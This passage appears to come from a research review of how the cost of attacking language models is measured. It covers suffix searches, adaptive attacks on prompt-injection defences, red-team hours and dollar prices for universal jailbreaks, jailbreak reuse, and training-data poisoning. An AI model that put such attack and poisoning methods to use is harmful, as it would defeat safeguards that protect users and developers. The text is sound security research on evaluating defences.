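The gradient search needed 20 times as many operations against the largest model as against the smallest. Most of that increase comes from the model's size, since by the formula the largest model uses about 14 times as many operations to process the same text. The largest model was also somewhat harder to fool, as the attack's success rate within 10 steps was 73%, compared with 99% for the smallest.

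An attacker who could choose would use the templates, which still succeeded 94% of the time against the largest model. The cost to that attacker rose by a factor of only 2.8. Ehghaghi and colleagues see this as consistent with earlier work, including a study by Howe and colleagues that found that size alone doesn't reliably make a model more robust, while more computation predictably makes attacks more successful.

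An attacker can also use less computing power by searching on a smaller model than the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues searched for suffixes on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried them on a different model with 8 billion parameters. The suffixes succeeded on 15% of requests, and further searching on the small model brought little improvement.

Ehghaghi and colleagues chose to count arithmetic operations because the count is the same on any hardware. The count therefore stays valid when computing gets cheaper, but it leaves out memory, delays and how much of the work can run in parallel. Converting it into hours or dollars requires a separate figure for the attacker's equipment.

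### Published defences against stronger attackers

A small attack budget can make a weak defence look strong. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models. For most of them, the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but those tests had used fixed lists of old attacks or automated searches with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues designed attacks for each defence, gave the attacks ample resources, and beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

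Several of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for someone else, such as a web page or an email. Against two of these, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while a search adapted to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks on one of the two defences and 178 on the other.

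These results don't show how much computing power it takes to break a defence, because the stronger attacks differed from the earlier ones in design as well as in resources. Nasr and colleagues also deliberately set no tight limit on computation, since they wanted to know whether each defence worked rather than how hard it was to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break in 24 hours is not secure in the sense that cryptography is.

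Ehghaghi and colleagues propose that defenders instead aim to make attacks require enough resources to deter realistic attackers. Needing a day on a computing cluster would deter someone who wants a rude poem, but probably not a criminal group that expects to steal millions. Such a defence can be worth having, provided its designers state what resources are needed to beat it and which attackers that would deter.

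### Hours of expert work

People still find attacks on language models that automated searches miss, so some testers measure the working time it takes to find them. The red team at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, simulates attackers to find weaknesses and looks for universal jailbreaks. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the team's head, defines these as recipes that consistently produce accurate harmful information over many exchanges, rather than a single toxic reply.

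The team got past the safeguards of every system it tested, but the time this took varied widely. Davies reported that the time some models resisted rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, but this difference applies only to certain kinds of request. Getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, so a single figure for a whole model could be very misleading.

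More capable models weren't reliably harder to jailbreak. In Davies's data, scores on capability tests accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. He credits the improvement in resistance to engineering work on safeguards.

In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the team had obtained hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Five months earlier, Davies had reported seven hours. The difference doesn't mean safeguards got worse, because the two figures probably concern different models, and the type of request can change the time 30-fold.

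The hours an attack takes also depend on the attackers' experience and tools. Davies said the team had worked on jailbreaks for two years, with most of the leading developers. A beginner might need weeks or never succeed. In one test that The Star describes, the team used its own algorithm to send a model thousands of questions. An hour with such a tool includes many queries, which a count of hours does not record.

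Better tools can also make an old figure obsolete. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When such a technique works, it replaces some of the expert's hours with computing time. Attackers can also have a language model write and revise their prompts, as both Nasr and colleagues and Ehghaghi and colleagues did in their tests.

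The full title of *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), on a defence developed at Anthropic, includes the phrase "thousands of hours of red teaming". These hours are added up over many people, so the total is evidence of how thoroughly people tested the defence, but not an estimate of how long a skilled attacker would need. A thousand people who each try for three hours may mostly repeat the same first ideas, whereas one expert working for 3,000 hours could build on earlier failures.

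### The price of a jailbreak in July 2026

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), working with the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, estimated attack costs in dollars for four leading models. They drew 1,000 random combinations from a set of 67 techniques, most adapted from public sources, and tested them on requests for help with attacks in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They called a combination universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of these domains.

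Total spending on each model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, was $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. No universal jailbreaks were found for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first:

cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination.

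They increased the result when the successful combinations were near-copies of each other, because a search takes longer when there is effectively only one weakness to find. The number of attempts per combination depends on how the attacker tests. In their calculation, confirming that a combination is universal takes 103 attempts, but the attacker can first drop the worst combinations after 8 attempts each.

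Suppose one combination in 50 works, one in ten passes the short test, and each attempt costs 20 cents. The short test reduces the average to 17.5 attempts per combination, so the search costs 50 × 17.5 × $0.20 = $175. Fully testing every combination would cost $1,030.

The method of calculation can change the price a great deal. These are three estimates for cyberattack requests to Grok 4.5, the first of them from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026):

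| Method | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Total spending divided by jailbreaks found | $24 |
| First jailbreak, with a short test | $206 |
| First jailbreak, with full tests only | $954 |

The estimates differ by a factor of 40, although the safeguards are the same. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain to break by the first method, but by the other two it is the most expensive of the four in which Timm and colleagues found a universal jailbreak. The order of the models was more stable, with Grok the cheapest and Gemini the next cheapest under every setting they tried. The figures are therefore better for ranking these models than for estimating what an attack costs.

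For Claude and GPT, the test gave only a lower bound of $14,200. Grok and Gemini have the same bound for biology, the one domain where the test found no universal jailbreak for either. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 1,000 would work, and the bound is the cost of a search at that success rate. It therefore depends mostly on the size of the test, and a test ten times as large with no successes would have produced a bound ten times as high.

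The dollar figures also leave out expertise. An experienced red-teamer chose 500 further combinations by hand, of which 385 (77%) were universal against Grok and 231 (46%) against Gemini, up from 6.3% and 1.8%. An attacker with this knowledge would need only a few tries. Timm and colleagues say their estimates assume access to their tools and are not absolute prices for other attackers, who would first have to build the software if they didn't have it.

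They also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which Nasr and colleagues consider essential, but they ran most models at high reasoning settings. They did so because longer reasoning before an answer generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. The amount of computation a defender uses can therefore change the resources an attacker needs.

### Reuse, falling prices and repeat tests

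The cost of finding an attack can be much higher than the cost of using it. If an attacker uses one jailbreak to get many harmful answers, then

cost per answer = search cost ÷ number of answers + price per attempt ÷ success rate.

Suppose a universal jailbreak costs $300 to find and 5 cents per attempt, and works 75% of the time. The first successful answer costs just over $300, but the average across 1,000 successful answers is 37 cents. If the finder posts the jailbreak online, other people have no search cost and pay about 7 cents per successful answer.

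Many of the attacks Hughes and colleagues found were less reusable. When they sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful answer only 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model. Each prompt also contained one specific request, so the attacker had to search again for each new request. Two attacks that take the same effort to find can therefore pose very different risks.

A reused attack may stop working, because developers block attacks that circulate widely, so Timm and colleagues adapted published attacks instead of copying them word for word. Spammers' word lists had a similar problem once filters retrained on them.

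The dollar cost of an attack also depends on market prices. If a provider halves its price per attempt, the estimated cost of a jailbreak halves too, even though the safeguards are no weaker. By contrast, an L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows the same changes in 2026 as in 2017, and anyone with a saved copy of a network can repeat the test.

Tests of commercial chat models are harder to repeat. A provider can change the model or its filters, or withdraw an old version. Timm and colleagues picked their combinations by hand, based on one person's experience, and another expert might have chosen better or worse ones. Testers also withhold the details of attacks that work, for safety reasons. Timm and colleagues share theirs only with developers, governments and established researchers.

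### Shares and counts in poisoning

The choice of unit can matter a great deal within a single poisoning experiment. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes by adding emails to its training data. Each email contained an entire English dictionary, so the filter learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. With 101 such emails in a training set of about 10,000, or 1%, the filter misjudged so much legitimate mail that it would have been useless to most users.

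The attack was much larger measured in words than in messages. The dictionary had 98,568 entries, roughly as many words as 340 ordinary emails in that collection. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues acknowledged that when the attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained about seven times as many words as all the original mail, or almost 90% of the total text.

Dictionary emails are also easy to catch. One defence measured how each message affected the filter before accepting it for training. In a small test, it rejected every dictionary email and no ordinary spam. It did not catch a more precise attack, which aimed to block one expected email, such as a competitor's bid. The attacker sent messages containing words the bid was likely to use. The filter misclassified the bid 32% of the time when 100 of these messages were added to 5,000 training emails and the attacker had guessed half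 the bid's words correctly. The two attacks used almost the same number of messages, but the second needed far less text and much more knowledge of the victim.

A share can also be misleading when the amount of training data grows. One percent of 10,000 emails is 100 messages, while 1% of a billion web pages is 10 million. Larger collections are harder to poison if an attack requires a fixed share of the data, but the extra data gives no protection if the attack requires a fixed number of documents. One hundred harmful pages in a billion are only 0.00001% of the total. In October 2025 the AI Security Institute said its work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested that poisoning may be easier than people had believed.

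Neither the share nor the number of poisoned training examples measures how much work or money an attack requires. Sending 101 emails costs almost nothing if the filter trains on everything it receives, but placing 100 documents in a curated collection could take months of work or require buying a trusted website.
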